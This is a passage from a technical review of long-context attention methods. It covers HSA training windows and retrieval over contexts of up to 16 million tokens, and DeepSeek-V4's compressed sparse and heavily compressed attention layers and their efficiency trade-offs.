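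A long window can also keep the model from learning the search. Hu, Zhou and colleagues found that HSA models trained from the start with a 4,000-token window did not generalize beyond that length, while a 512-token window had not caused this problem. They fixed it by starting training with a short window and selecting every chunk, then lengthening the window and selecting fewer chunks. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on contexts of up to 32,000 tokens scored above 90% on most retrieval tasks with contexts of up to 16 million tokens. The failure with the longer window agrees with Cabannes and colleagues' finding that long windows reduce the pressure on recurrent layers to learn long-range recall.

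Some released models also use content-based selection. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open models from DeepSeek, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters, that accept a million tokens. Their layers alternate between two designs. Compressed Sparse Attention merges every few tokens into one entry, and each query attends only to the best-matching entries. Heavily Compressed Attention merges many more tokens into each entry, and each query attends to every entry. At a million tokens, the larger model uses 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2.

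Both kinds of layer also have a window of recent, uncompressed tokens and a learned term in the softmax denominator that acts as a sink, like the one in gpt-oss. Compression saves most of the memory a search would otherwise need, but beyond the window the model attends to merged entries instead of the original tokens' keys and values. DeepSeek-V4 therefore chooses by content but lacks full attention's lossless access to distant text.
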